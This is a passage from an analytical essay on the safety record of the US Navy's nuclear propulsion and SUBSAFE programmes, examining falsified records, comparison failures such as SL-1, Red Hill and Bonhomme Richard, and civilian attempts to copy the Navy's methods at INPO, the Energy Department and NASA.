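Naval Reactors (2025) states that none of the Yale, New York University and Johns Hopkins studies of its personnel showed any cancer risk linked to radiation. This overstates the findings of the expanded shipyard study, though the risk for most workers is tiny. The median radiation worker received 0.82 millisieverts over a career, which at the estimated rate would raise the risk of dying from a solid cancer by about 0.04 per cent of its usual level. Workers from the early decades had more reason for concern. Naval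 Reactors' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program Annual Reports on Environmental Monitoring and Radioactive Waste* (2017) shows that the programme's total exposure in 2016 was about 3 per cent of its 1966 peak.

The alarming result came from researchers who did not have access to the Navy's records. Later studies by researchers with access were mostly reassuring, probably because the better data corrected a mistake. But these studies all use doses that the Navy and its shipyards measured and recorded, so their value depends on whether people in the programme keep honest records.

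### Five violations

People in and around the programme have not always kept honest records. Four of the five best-known violations involved deliberate rule-breaking. The fifth, a leak from USS Houston, was a fault that nobody noticed.

| Violation | Time before discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| False reactor chemistry records, USS Hampton | More than a month | Routine inspection |
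| Radioactive leak, USS Houston | About two years | Water spilled on a sailor during maintenance |
| Exam cheating, Charleston | At least seven years | A sailor reported an offer of answers |
| False steel tests, Bradken | 32 years | A colleague noticed altered test records |
| Improper welds, Newport News | Unclear | Other shipbuilders reported them |

Technicians on Hampton had to test the reactor's cooling water regularly, because its chemistry affects corrosion and unexpected radioactivity in it can be an early sign of damaged fuel. In 2007 they skipped tests and invented the results, and the supervisors who reviewed the logs did not stop them. Inspectors caught the fraud in September, and the Navy confirmed it publicly the next month. The Navy removed the captain, punished members of the crew and said the reactor was unharmed. The episode casts some doubt on Naval Reactors' claim of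 zero accidents, because the crew had stopped doing one of the tests that would reveal a damaged core.

A valve on the submarine Houston seeped water with traces of radioactivity, and neither the crew's checks nor the Navy's harbour monitoring revealed it. The Navy disclosed the leak in August 2008, about two weeks after discovering it, and later traced it back to June 2006. During that time the submarine had visited ports in Japan, Guam and Hawaii. The Navy first estimated the total release at less than half a microcurie, so the leak was far less harmful than the Navy's later fuel leak at Red Hill in Hawaii. Naval Reactors reports that all its ships and facilities together release less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity near shore each year, a limit 4,000 times as high. Houston's leak was too small to affect these yearly totals, so nobody could have discovered it from the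 public reports.

The cheating at Charleston, South Carolina, involved the people who trained reactor operators. Senior sailors had to pass written exams to qualify as supervisors on the training reactors, and some of them shared the answers. One sailor who was offered the answers refused them and reported it. The Navy announced the investigation on 4 February 2014, and by August it was expelling at least 34 sailors. The failure was serious because the programme relies heavily on the quality of its people, and for at least seven years its exams could not reliably show that some instructors understood the plant.

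### The steel and the welds

Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, made steel castings for submarine hulls. Its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel between 1985 and 2017, both before and after Bradken bought the foundry. In the toughness test, a swinging hammer breaks a notched bar of chilled metal, and the energy absorbed shows how well the steel resists cracking. Thomas told investigators she changed some failing results because she thought testing the steel at −73°C was stupid. The requirement provides a safety margin against brittle steel in a hull that may have to survive an explosion.

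A colleague discovered the altered records in 2017. Bradken told the Navy but wrongly suggested that the discrepancies were not fraud, which delayed the Navy's efforts to assess the danger. In 2020 the company paid $10.9 million to settle the case. Thomas pleaded guilty in 2021 and was sentenced in 2022 to two and a half years in prison. Prosecutors did not allege that any hull had failed, but the Navy had to spend more on checks and maintenance to keep the submarines safe. Submarines serve for more than thirty years, so the fleet in 2026 still includes boats built during the fraud.

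SUBSAFE's objective quality evidence failed badly in this case. An auditor who traced a casting through its records would have found a complete file with the right signature and a passing result. To detect the fraud, someone had to compare the certificates with the foundry's original test data or retest the metal. If the Navy's checks had had a 10 per cent chance of exposing the fraud each year, the fraud would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of lasting 32 years (0.9³²). The real yearly chance of detection was probably much lower, though Bradken is the worst known case and other suppliers' frauds may be easier to find.

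At Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, which builds carriers and parts of submarines, welders heated the metal before welding for too short a time or not at all, Janes reported. Heating thick steel before welding slows its cooling and makes cracks less likely. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that other shipbuilders discovered the violations and that the yard's president said some of the welders had knowingly violated procedures. The company informed the Navy and the Justice Department, and the violations became public in late September 2024.

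HII, the yard's owner, described the problem as limited. It told investors that fewer than two dozen welders had not consistently followed procedures, Janes reported. Fabey's *HII acknowledges welding shortcuts on carriers and submarines as lawmakers investigate* reports that the company saw no sign of malicious intent, though a welder can skip a step to save time without meaning harm. According to the first reports, the affected welds on ships already in service were on non-critical components. By early October the Navy had identified three affected vessels and was examining welds on 23 more that were under construction or in maintenance, Air Force Times reported. One of the three was a submarine named after Rickover. The Navy Secretary asked the Justice Department to look into possible breach of contract or false claims, according to ArcaMax, and members of Congress opened their own inquiry.

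The yard had a similar problem earlier, when it belonged to Northrop Grumman. Fein reported that weak welds led the Navy to tie up the first three Virginia-class submarines, and that the investigation spread to other submarines and to carriers. Fein wrote in *Navy Report* that the Navy eventually decided the crews were safe because a bad weld in the piping was unlikely to fail and would leak before it broke. The engineering conclusion may well have been right, but the earlier scandal did not prevent another group of welders at the same yard from breaking the rules.

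### Whether the system caught its own faults

In the Navy's favour, people inside the programme or its suppliers exposed all five problems, all five became public, and none caused a known accident. The Navy also punished people whose misconduct had done no visible damage, which many organisations would be reluctant to do.

But this account gives "the system" too much credit. Only Hampton's false records were found through a scheduled inspection. Houston's leak became obvious when water fell on someone, and in the other three cases the Navy depended on a person who noticed something wrong and was willing to report it. A good safety culture makes such people more common, and Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE deserve some credit for that. They deserve less in the Bradken case, because Bradken was a private company that misled the Navy once it knew of the problem. The formal checks did worst where auditors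 accepted a supplier's signature without repeating the test it certified.

These cases don't give critics much support either. An outside licensing body would also have received Bradken's false certificates, and would have caught the fraud only if it had retested the steel or compared the certificates with the original data. Independence gives an inspector less reason to ignore problems, but it doesn't make forged results easier to detect. The Navy also had rules against every practice in the five cases. It failed to make sure that people followed them, but the cases don't suggest that it ignored accidental hazards.

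We cannot estimate how many violations remain hidden, because we know only about the ones that someone found. The large safety margins in naval engineering make this harder. A casting can be weaker than certified and still be strong enough for every dive the submarine makes. The margin protects the crew, but it also prevents the failure that would have exposed the false test.

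## Military programmes that had worse records

Several other military programmes had worse safety records than Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, so belonging to the defence establishment is not enough to make people careful about accidents. The most informative ones share something important with those two. SL-1, an Army reactor, had the same civilian sponsor as the Navy's reactors. Soviet submarines had similar machinery and the same purpose, and the US Navy's surface ships and fuel depots belong to the same service. No two programmes differ in only one respect, but each comparison rules out some possible explanations for the success of Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE.

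### The Army's reactor in Idaho

SL-1 was a small prototype reactor for powering remote military bases. On 3 January 1961, three servicemen were reassembling the drives of its control rods, which absorb neutrons to restrain the chain reaction. The central rod rose about 20 inches very quickly, power surged, and a steam explosion killed all three men. The investigators never established why the rod moved so far. They thought the least implausible explanation was that it had stuck, then come free while someone was pulling hard on it.

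The investigation board concluded in the Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961) that a prudent operator would have stopped running the reactor before the accident. Control rods had often failed to move freely. The core was also losing boron, which absorbs neutrons, so it had less margin against an accidental start. Specialists who reviewed the boron problem intensively recommended ending the routine fuel inspections and continuing to operate the reactor.

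Nobody was clearly in charge. A contractor, Combustion Engineering, was responsible for the reactor, but soldiers ran it around the clock, without a contractor's supervisor on routine night shifts. The contractor's project manager spent about half his time in Connecticut. In November 1960 he asked the commission to confirm in writing that night supervisors were unnecessary, and he had received no answer when the reactor exploded. Officials in Idaho and in the Army's reactor office believed that adding supervisors would partly defeat the purpose of gaining experience with soldiers running the plant by themselves.

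Independent checks had also lapsed. In 1958 the commission's safety reviewers approved operation at up to 3 megawatts of heat and asked for a new hazards report before any increase. The Idaho office later allowed 4.7 megawatts, an increase it did not consider significant, and never asked for another review. The office's own staff visited to appraise safety but did not inspect the nuclear side.

Rickover's programme worked with the same commission as SL-1 in the same years and also used water-cooled reactors. Both had cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, so removing the contractor's financial reason to cut corners was not enough. Schedule pressure seems to have mattered little, since the commission had decided not to give SL-1's development work high priority. The clearest differences are that Naval Reactors had a single director with authority over the whole plant and many engineers at headquarters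 who read the reports of problems.

SL-1 is weaker evidence about military agencies than its Army label suggests, because the Defense Department had no formal responsibility for the reactor and the board absolved the military crew as a group. A civilian agency had failed to supervise the reactor. That agency learned from the accident, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024). Two-page procedures grew into thick books, and some reactors at the site stayed shut for two years while committees reviewed them.

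### Soviet submarines

The Soviet navy ran compact reactors in submarines for the same strategic reasons as the US Navy. K-19, its first nuclear-powered missile submarine, lost coolant from a reactor in the North Atlantic on 4 July 1961. The boat had no built-in emergency cooling system, so men entered the reactor compartment to weld one together. Eight of them died of radiation within three weeks. In May 1968, part of the fuel in a reactor on K-27 melted, and by most accounts nine men died.

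The accident on K-431 closely resembled the one at SL-1. In August 1985 a crew was refuelling the submarine at a yard near Vladivostok. As a crane raised the reactor's lid, the control rods came up with it, causing an explosion that killed ten men. The American report on SL-1, which described what happens when someone lifts a control rod out of a shut-down reactor, had been public for 24 years.

These accidents show that a reactor programme is not safe just because it is naval and military, but the Soviet and US programmes differed in too many ways for the accidents to show what made the US record better. K-27's reactors used a molten mixture of lead and bismuth as coolant, which the US Navy did not adopt. Soviet leaders were in a hurry to match American missile submarines when K-19 was built. Separate ministries and design bureaus shared the work, with no equivalent of Rickover's two posts.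 The Soviet government kept the accidents secret for years, so much of what outsiders know about the decisions behind them comes from veterans and later disclosures.

### The same Navy at sea and in port

The US Navy's surface fleet is a closer comparison. The destroyer Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan in June 2017, killing seven sailors, and the destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore that August, killing ten. The Navy concluded that both accidents were avoidable. Congressional auditors found that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017. Those ships were so busy that they had no set periods for training. On John S. McCain, some sailors on the bridge were on loan from a ship with different steering controls, and confusion over who had control of the steering led to the collision.

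Commanders in the Pacific had kept ships with lapsed certifications at sea by approving plans to manage the risk. The officers who needed the ships therefore had considerable influence over whether the ships were judged fit to sail. SUBSAFE avoids this by having a separate technical authority.

The crews that ran San Francisco and Connecticut into the sea floor had nuclear-trained officers but made serious navigation errors. Within a single boat, the Navy had better results for the hazards that the two programmes cover than for navigation, which they leave out, so the difference can't be explained simply by submariners being more careful people.

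On 12 July 2020 a fire started aboard USS Bonhomme Richard, an amphibious assault ship under repair in San Diego. It burned for about five days, spread to 11 of the 14 decks and did more than $3 billion of damage, according to the U.S. Navy's *Major Fires Review* (2021). The Navy scrapped the ship. Criminal investigators concluded that it was arson, but a military judge acquitted the sailor the Navy had charged. The Navy's investigators mainly wanted to know why nobody had stopped the fire.

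The U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances Surrounding the Fire Onboard USS Bonhomme Richard* (2021) found an ill-prepared crew, a ship in poor condition, badly coordinated fire services and no effective oversight. Firefighters from the base took 35 minutes after arriving to get a hose line to the compartment where the fire began. The commander of the Pacific Fleet added that the Navy's official list of commands did not clearly define who oversaw a ship under repair. Many senior leaders thought the oversight depended largely on the personalities involved.

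The Navy already had a manual for preventing such fires, written after a fire destroyed the submarine Miami in 2012 and initially meant for submarines and naval shipyards. According to USNI Blog, Vice Admiral Scott Conn, who led the investigation, concluded that the Navy had identified the right lessons from Miami but failed to apply them rigorously. The office responsible for the manual was part of NAVSEA, the command that also runs SUBSAFE, but it lacked technical authority over the manual. From 2016 to 2020 it acted as if it had that authority, though no document granted it. NAVSEA therefore had a submarine programme with a formal power to refuse and a fire programme without one, and the fire programme failed. This comparison is about the closest in the record to isolating the effect of that power, although people also fear a flooding submarine more than a cluttered storage deck.

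The Major Fires Review covered 15 events between 2008 and 2020. All but one were fires, and only one, the Miami fire, was on a submarine. Submarines make up roughly a quarter of the fleet, so if fires struck ships at random, there would be about a one in ten chance that 14 fires would include at most one on a submarine. The low count is therefore too weak as evidence to show that submariners prevent fires better. Some of the damaged ships were nuclear-powered, including the carrier George Washington, so good reactor practice did not automatically spread to the rest of a ship.

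### Red Hill

The Red Hill leak is the best test for domestic harms, because the Navy polluted a public water supply in the United States. The Navy stored fuel in huge underground tanks at Red Hill, Hawaii, close to a drinking-water well. On 6 May 2021 workers took a shortcut while moving jet fuel, and two pipe joints burst. The U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the 6 May 2021 and 20 November 2021 Incidents* (2022) puts the spill at 20,957 gallons, or about 79,000 litres. A pump sent most of it into a drain line in the fire-suppression system, where it stayed unnoticed for six months.

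Officials at Red Hill thought only 1,618 gallons had leaked. They noticed a tank was about 20,000 gallons short, but believed the fuel had flowed into other pipes and did not report the shortfall to senior leaders, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2022). On 20 November a worker accidentally drove the passenger cart of a small train into a valve on the drain line and cracked the pipe. Most of the line was plastic, although the building code called for steel. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2024) reported that fuel then entered a well that supplied 90,000 people, and about 4,000 families had to leave their homes for months.

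On 21 and 22 November the Navy announced that the water was safe, but it had done no laboratory tests to confirm this, according to ABC News. Residents began complaining of a chemical smell on 27 November, and the Navy shut the well the next day. On 29 November the base commander told residents that there was no immediate sign that the water was unsafe and that he and his staff were drinking it. The same day, Hawaii's health department advised everyone on the system not to drink it.

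One detail in the Navy's findings fits the critics' argument well. The base's assessment of risks to its water covered natural hazards and "malevolent acts", but not accidental releases. Its emergency plan included steps for deliberate contamination that would also have worked for a fuel leak, but the leaders on the spot did not know the plan existed. However, a 2018 federal law requires civilian waterworks to assess the same two kinds of risk, so the omission is not peculiar to the military and may have come from Congress.

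Red Hill also counts against the critics' revised argument that security agencies neglect accidents unless their own forces are at risk. The Navy failed to protect the well even though it had a strong selfish reason to do so, since sailors, their families and the base commander were among those drinking the water.

Outside regulators were already involved through a consent order that the Navy signed in 2015 after an earlier leak in 2014, according to EPA's *About the Fuel Releases at the Red Hill Bulk Fuel Storage Facility*. Their oversight did not prevent the disaster, partly because the Navy never told the state about the fuel missing after May. But the state warned residents while the Navy was still reassuring them, and it ordered the Navy to remove the fuel from the tanks. A regulator that depends on the operator for information can be slow to discover a fault and still be very useful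 once the fault is public.

The courts have held the Navy only partly to account. A judge ruled for a group of families in 2025 and awarded them $540,500 for emotional distress, according to *Military Families Win in Case over Fuel-Tainted Water from Red Hill Spill* (2025), while the cleanup and closure have cost more than $2 billion. Law360's *Feindt v. United States of America* (2026) reports that a judge reluctantly dismissed claims by service members in May 2026. *Judge Dismisses 1 Pearl Harbor Water Pollution Case Based On Feres Doctrine* (2026), published by Mealey's, explains that American law bars service members from suing the government over injuries connected with active duty. Civilians living near a military hazard can therefore put legal pressure on the government that service members cannot.

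### Authority, expertise, schedules and checks

| Programme | Final authority | Expertise | Schedule pressure | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | One director | Engineers make and review each decision | Real, and falls on the director | Second laboratory, invited outside reviews |
| SL-1 | Split between contractor and commission offices | Crew trained only for routine shifts | Low | No full safety review after early 1959 |
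| Soviet submarines | Split between ministries and navy | Capable designers, uneven practice | High for K-19 | Secret, so hard to judge |
| Destroyers in 2017 | Commanders who needed the ships | Gaps in bridge training | High | Certifications allowed to lapse |
| Bonhomme Richard | Unclear during repairs | Crew unready for a fire in port | Moderate | Fire-manual office lacked authority |
| Red Hill | Four commands | Supply command doing engineering work | No clear evidence | State and federal regulators, poorly informed |

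Divided authority appears in nearly all the failures, and poor expertise and weak checks are more consistent features of them than schedule pressure. Schedule pressure was high on the destroyers but low at SL-1, and it is also high at Naval Reactors, so it does not distinguish the failures from the success.

Two admirals who studied Red Hill disagreed about the command structure. Christopher Cavanaugh, a nuclear-trained officer, expected to find confusing gaps and overlaps, but judged that the arrangement was complex and "fairly well defined". He thought people had not used the authority they had. James Waters, who led a second inquiry three months later, thought the arrangement as practised had helped to cause the contamination. Both agreed that no one had taken charge, and Waters noted that even afterwards the regional commander could not identify who should have. Three headquarters also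 disagreed about who was responsible for maintaining the fire-suppression system, and its waste line went more than two years without maintenance.

The commander of the Pacific Fleet wanted to fix the Red Hill fuel depot by borrowing from the Navy's nuclear programme. He cited Rickover, asked for the formality of the nuclear power community, and proposed an inspection team like the one that examines nuclear-powered ships. The Navy already had these methods but had not applied them to a fuel depot on land. It eventually closed Red Hill instead, and by July 2026 workers had begun to cut up about ten miles of pipeline, according to Navy Closure Task Force-Red Hill's *Red Hill Highlights* (2026).

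### Regulators that stay inside defence

Britain and Australia have tried to separate the regulator from the operator without moving all the regulation out of defence. The Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator's *Difference in Regulatory Landscapes* describes both arrangements. In Britain the civilian Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses nuclear sites. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator regulates where the armed forces are exempt from the civilian law. It authorises particular posts in the submarine and nuclear-weapons programmes, under conditions that match the civilian ones as far as possible. It is part of the Defence Safety Authority, and the defence secretary appoints that authority's head.

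Australia plans to buy American nuclear submarines in the early 2030s and later to build its own with Britain. Anyone doing regulated work on the submarines, their facilities or their nuclear material needs a licence from a new regulator. The licences are legally binding and come with conditions, unlike the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advice to Naval Reactors.

The Australian regulator is separate from the navy and from the agency acquiring the submarines, but it answers to the defence minister, who is also responsible for getting the submarines delivered. Critics in and outside Parliament objected that this is not real independence, since a minister under pressure over a late submarine could use the regulator's budget or appointments to influence it. The government answered that a body set up by statute, outside the military chain of command, can refuse a licence whatever the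 navy wants, and that a regulator of secret reactors has to work within defence. Separation from the operator protects inspectors from the captain or project manager whose work they inspect, but gives them much less protection against pressure from the minister.

In January 2012, staff at the Royal Navy's test reactor at Vulcan, in the north of Scotland, found radioactivity in the cooling water, a sign of a tiny breach in the fuel cladding. The defence regulator knew, and Scotland's environmental regulator was told in confidence, but Parliament was not told until March 2014. The breach was harmless to the public. The episode suggests that secrecy can keep the public from learning about a fault even when a regulator inside defence is well informed about it.

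The dispute was still open in 2026. In November 2025, a British taskforce had made 47 recommendations for simplifying nuclear regulation. *Navigating Responsible Stewardship of Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (Kwong and Dalton, 2026) listed the balance between civil and military oversight among the questions that Australia and Brazil still have to settle. One contributor, Veronica Taylor, sees Australia's approach as a useful model because it is more open than the law requires. Another, Art Cotterell, argues that talk of public approval can leave out the communities most directly affected. Australia has no nuclear submarines yet, so its regulator has no accident record that could help settle the dispute.

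### Whether military organisations learn

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, gave a general explanation for failures like these in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. He argued that military organisations learn poorly from their mistakes because secrecy keeps one unit from hearing about another's errors, people who expect blame hide or reinterpret what happened, and each part of the organisation protects its own interests when deciding what the lesson was.

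One of his cases dates from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal to take off, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them on the runway.

The later American cases fit Sagan's account fairly well. The Major Fires Review found consistent under-reporting, and no single organisation was responsible for both sharing the lessons of fires and checking that ships followed them. Safety inquiries had to pause when criminal investigators arrived, and the one into the Miami fire never finished. After the Bonhomme Richard fire, investigators recommended holding 36 people accountable, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy releases extensive Bonhomme Richard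 fire report, Major Fires Review* (2021). Punishing negligence may deter it, but it also gives witnesses in later inquiries a reason to withhold information.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations, chiefly Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley, had reached more hopeful conclusions by watching dangerous work that rarely goes wrong. On aircraft carriers they saw that crews trained constantly and that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck could stop a landing. Sagan contrasted their work with the theory that complex systems must eventually fail. La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had misread them. He said they had described how a few unusual organisations stay reliable with great effort, and had never promised that others could do the same or that it would last.

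After that reply, the two sides are closer than they first appear, since the obstacles Sagan describes are common and organisations like those the Berkeley group studied are rare. Naval Reactors looks like one of the rare ones, but a clean accident record cannot prove it. American nuclear weapons had never detonated by accident either, and Sagan found the problems by studying near misses. GAO similarly read the event reports from the Navy's prototype reactors and found mostly blown fuses, but nobody outside the programme has published a comparable review of the reports from ships at sea. The Navy that runs those flight decks also ran Red Hill, so reliability seems to belong more to particular activities than to a whole organisation.

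### Choosing cases by their outcomes

People cite Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE because they succeeded. The failures in this section have the opposite selection bias, because disasters lead to detailed investigations, while few people write about a fuel depot that has never leaked.

Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators interpret an organisation. If a certified submarine had sunk, an investigator might well have called SUBSAFE's three vetoes and Naval Reactors' overlapping sections confused, or "management by committee", Cavanaugh's phrase for the practice at Red Hill. The divided authority in the table is therefore weaker evidence than its frequency suggests. The comparison within NAVSEA is more reliable, because the fire-manual office's lack of authority is documented rather than an impression.

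A fairer test would start from a list drawn up before anyone knew the results, such as the Navy's list of the 48 fuel storage sites it managed around the world. The Pacific Fleet's commander asked for a review of those sites and warned that Red Hill might not be an outlier. Comparing the sites that had a clear owner, trained engineers and outside inspection with those that did not would reveal more about what prevents accidents than another study of the Navy's two best programmes.

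## Attempts to copy the programmes in civilian agencies and industry

When an organisation adopts the Navy's methods, we can compare its results before and after. This removes many of the differences that spoil a comparison between a submarine and a fuel depot, for example, so copying is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether the methods work elsewhere. It is still a poor experiment, because most of the adopters acted after a disaster, when results would probably have improved anyway, and they changed many other things at the same time.

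### Rickover's warning and the commercial reactors

In May 1979, two months after the meltdown at Three Mile Island, Rickover explained his programme to a House subcommittee. He said people often asked him how he ran it, and that he was dismayed when they expected a simple trick. He argued that each part depended on all the others, so nobody could pick out one part and expect it to work alone.

He also described how naval and commercial plants differ in size and use. They differed at least as much in organisation. Rickover controlled the design of every naval reactor and the training of every operator, whereas dozens of utilities ran the commercial plants, and few of those plants were alike.

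The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, after a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral and the first captain of Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine. His successor, Zack Pate, and many of the early staff had also served in nuclear submarines.

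Joseph Rees, a political scientist, studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' position after Three Mile Island, when another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each company had a reason to worry about the others. INPO sends inspection teams to every plant, including staff on loan from other utilities. It grades each plant from 1 to 5 and keeps the grades from the public, but the companies' chief executives learn at an annual meeting how their peers did. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

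These inspections resemble SUBSAFE's audits by colleagues, and INPO also took from the nuclear navy its formal procedures, constant training and interest in small faults. But INPO lacked the Navy's power to refuse, and could not close a plant, choose its staff or change its design. This weakness mattered at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors had criticised the management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Pate then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

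Rees concluded that pressure from other utilities worked partly because the NRC had the legal power to close a plant. The best-known civilian copy of the nuclear navy therefore succeeded alongside an outside licensing body, which Naval Reactors does not have.

American plants did improve a great deal. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times per year of operation, and by the mid-1990s about once. Over the same period and the next few years, the plants' output rose from less than 60 per cent of the maximum possible to about 90 per cent. No American commercial reactor has melted since Three Mile Island. Only about a tenth of the industry's 5,000 reactor-years came before that accident, so if the risk had never changed, the only meltdown would have had about a 10 per cent chance of falling so early. This calculation has the same flaw as the one for Thresher, because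 the accident itself determines where the early period ends.

INPO deserves only part of the credit. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, including those on operator training and control rooms. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that reactors in deregulated electricity markets raised their output by about 10 per cent relative to the rest, so some of the later gain probably came from competition and from larger, more specialised owners. INPO's inspections also missed one of the industry's worst faults. In 2002, after years of inspections by both INPO and the NRC, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

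### Tiger Teams at the weapons plants

The Energy Department was already one of the parent agencies of Naval Reactors when its nuclear weapons plants became a national scandal in the late 1980s. In March 1989 James Watkins, a retired admiral who had worked under Rickover and later led the Navy, became energy secretary. In June the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Watkins announced a ten-point plan the same month. He said that safety and the environment would come before production, and he created inspection groups, called Tiger Teams, to assess the sites' condition.

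By 1992 the teams had examined 35 sites and recorded thousands of faults, which shows how badly the department's ordinary oversight had worked. The teams copied Naval Reactors' habit of sending senior outsiders to look for trouble. But scientists at the national laboratories complained that the teams treated trivial and serious problems much alike. In 1995 an outside task force on the laboratories, led by the former Motorola chairman Robert Galvin, blamed excessive oversight for high costs and poor morale.

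It is hard to say whether Watkins made the plants safer. Rocky Flats stopped its plutonium work in late 1989 and never resumed production, because the end of the Cold War soon removed most of the demand for new warheads. The halt itself reduced the chances of an accident. Congress had also created an independent board in 1988 to oversee the department's nuclear facilities, so Watkins was not the only new source of pressure to improve safety.

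Watkins also lacked most of what made inspections effective at Naval Reactors. Contractors ran the sites, and the department had too few engineers of its own to judge their work in detail. He held office for just under four years, less than half of a Naval Reactors director's standard term. His most durable reform was probably a 1990 order on the conduct of operations. It drew on INPO's guidelines and set rules for tasks such as keeping logs and handing over between shifts. The department still has an order of this kind, which survived a change of leadership more easily than the inspections did.

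### The Columbia board's comparison

NASA's exchange with the Navy had been running for about six months when Columbia broke up. Foam from the fuel tank had punctured the shuttle's wing during launch, and managers had grown used to foam strikes. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, chaired the board that investigated the accident, though its members also included academics and Air Force officers.

NASA had tried a similar reform after the Challenger accident. A presidential commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that NASA set up the office but did not give it that authority, so each space centre kept its own safety staff, who answered to the centre's director. By 2003 one person held four safety jobs that were supposed to check one another, spread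 across headquarters, a space centre and the shuttle programme.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that checks rockets for the Air Force. It found that NASA waived its own requirements more easily than SUBSAFE did, and that dissenters at NASA struggled to be heard. The Navy taught its people about the loss of the submarines Thresher and Scorpion, while NASA did not use its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers. The board also considered SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure, whereas the shuttle programme had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade and its manager had to trade safety against cost and schedule.

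According to the board, rockets that the Aerospace Corporation verified failed 2.9 per cent of the time, against 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. But the two groups may have used different rockets, and new designs fail more often than proven ones, so the figures do not isolate the effect of independent checking.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on both sides of the academic dispute described earlier to explain why organisations fail. It used research on high-reliability organisations to describe the culture NASA needed. It also used the theory that complex systems must eventually fail, which it took as a warning against simply adding layers of protection. The board considered recommending better procedures or grounding the shuttle, but decided that a change of structure had the best chance of success. It recommended an independent technical authority that would own the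 technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The board credited both Navy programmes with this separation. That description fits SUBSAFE, but at Naval Reactors one director is responsible for both safety and delivering the reactors. The two programmes therefore cannot both be evidence that a separate authority is essential. In both, engineers with deep knowledge of the equipment decide on departures from technical requirements, and nobody whose main concern is the schedule can overrule them.

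### What NASA set up and then changed

NASA announced an engineering and safety centre in Virginia in July 2003, before the board had finished its work. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Committee on Science, complained that NASA was "trumpeting changes in its safety organization" that did not seem to address the problems the board had found. His complaint appears in the committee's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), the record of a hearing that September.

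NASA set up its technical authority over the next year and a half, under the agency's chief engineer. He appointed senior engineers as warrant holders, each responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's main engines, or a discipline, such as materials. A programme manager who wanted to depart from a technical requirement needed a warrant holder's approval. This copied SUBSAFE's division of powers fairly closely. In 2005 Leveson and colleagues simulated the new system and found that it could either strengthen itself or decay, depending largely on whether it kept its credibility and its best engineers.

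NASA gave it little time to do either. Michael Griffin became administrator in April 2005, and early in 2006 the agency abolished the warrants and gave the engineering authority to the directors of its space centres. A sensible argument for the change was that most of NASA's engineers worked at the centres and the warrants had complicated the lines of command. Funding for the engineers still came from outside the programmes they checked. But a centre director also wants the centre's projects to succeed, so the new arrangement was less independent than the one the board had asked for.

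The first serious test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery until the agency had redesigned some foam on the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their dissent but did not appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

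This was a clear improvement on Challenger, where the engineers' objections never reached the people at the top. Under SUBSAFE, however, either objection would have stopped the certification. Griffin's power was closer to that of the director of Naval Reactors, who can also hear a dissent and overrule it, but Griffin had not spent decades working in one technology or personally chosen his staff.

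The shuttle flew 22 times after the Columbia accident without losing another crew, but that record is almost no evidence of whether the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be about 68 per cent. NASA had also redesigned the external tank and begun inspecting the shuttle's heat shield in orbit, and either change could have reduced the risk without the technical authority.

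Reviewers have given NASA mixed verdicts. In 2005 a task group accepted its plan for the technical authority, but seven members, including Rickover's former deputy William Wegner, wrote separately that NASA's leaders still lacked rigour. In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its crew because engineers were not confident in its thrusters. Officials linked this caution to the lessons of the two shuttle disasters. Yet the investigation NASA published in February 2026 blamed the mission's problems on leadership and cultural failures as well as faulty hardware. NASA has kept formal technical authorities for two decades, so some of what it copied has lasted, but it has not reproduced SUBSAFE as a whole.

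### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

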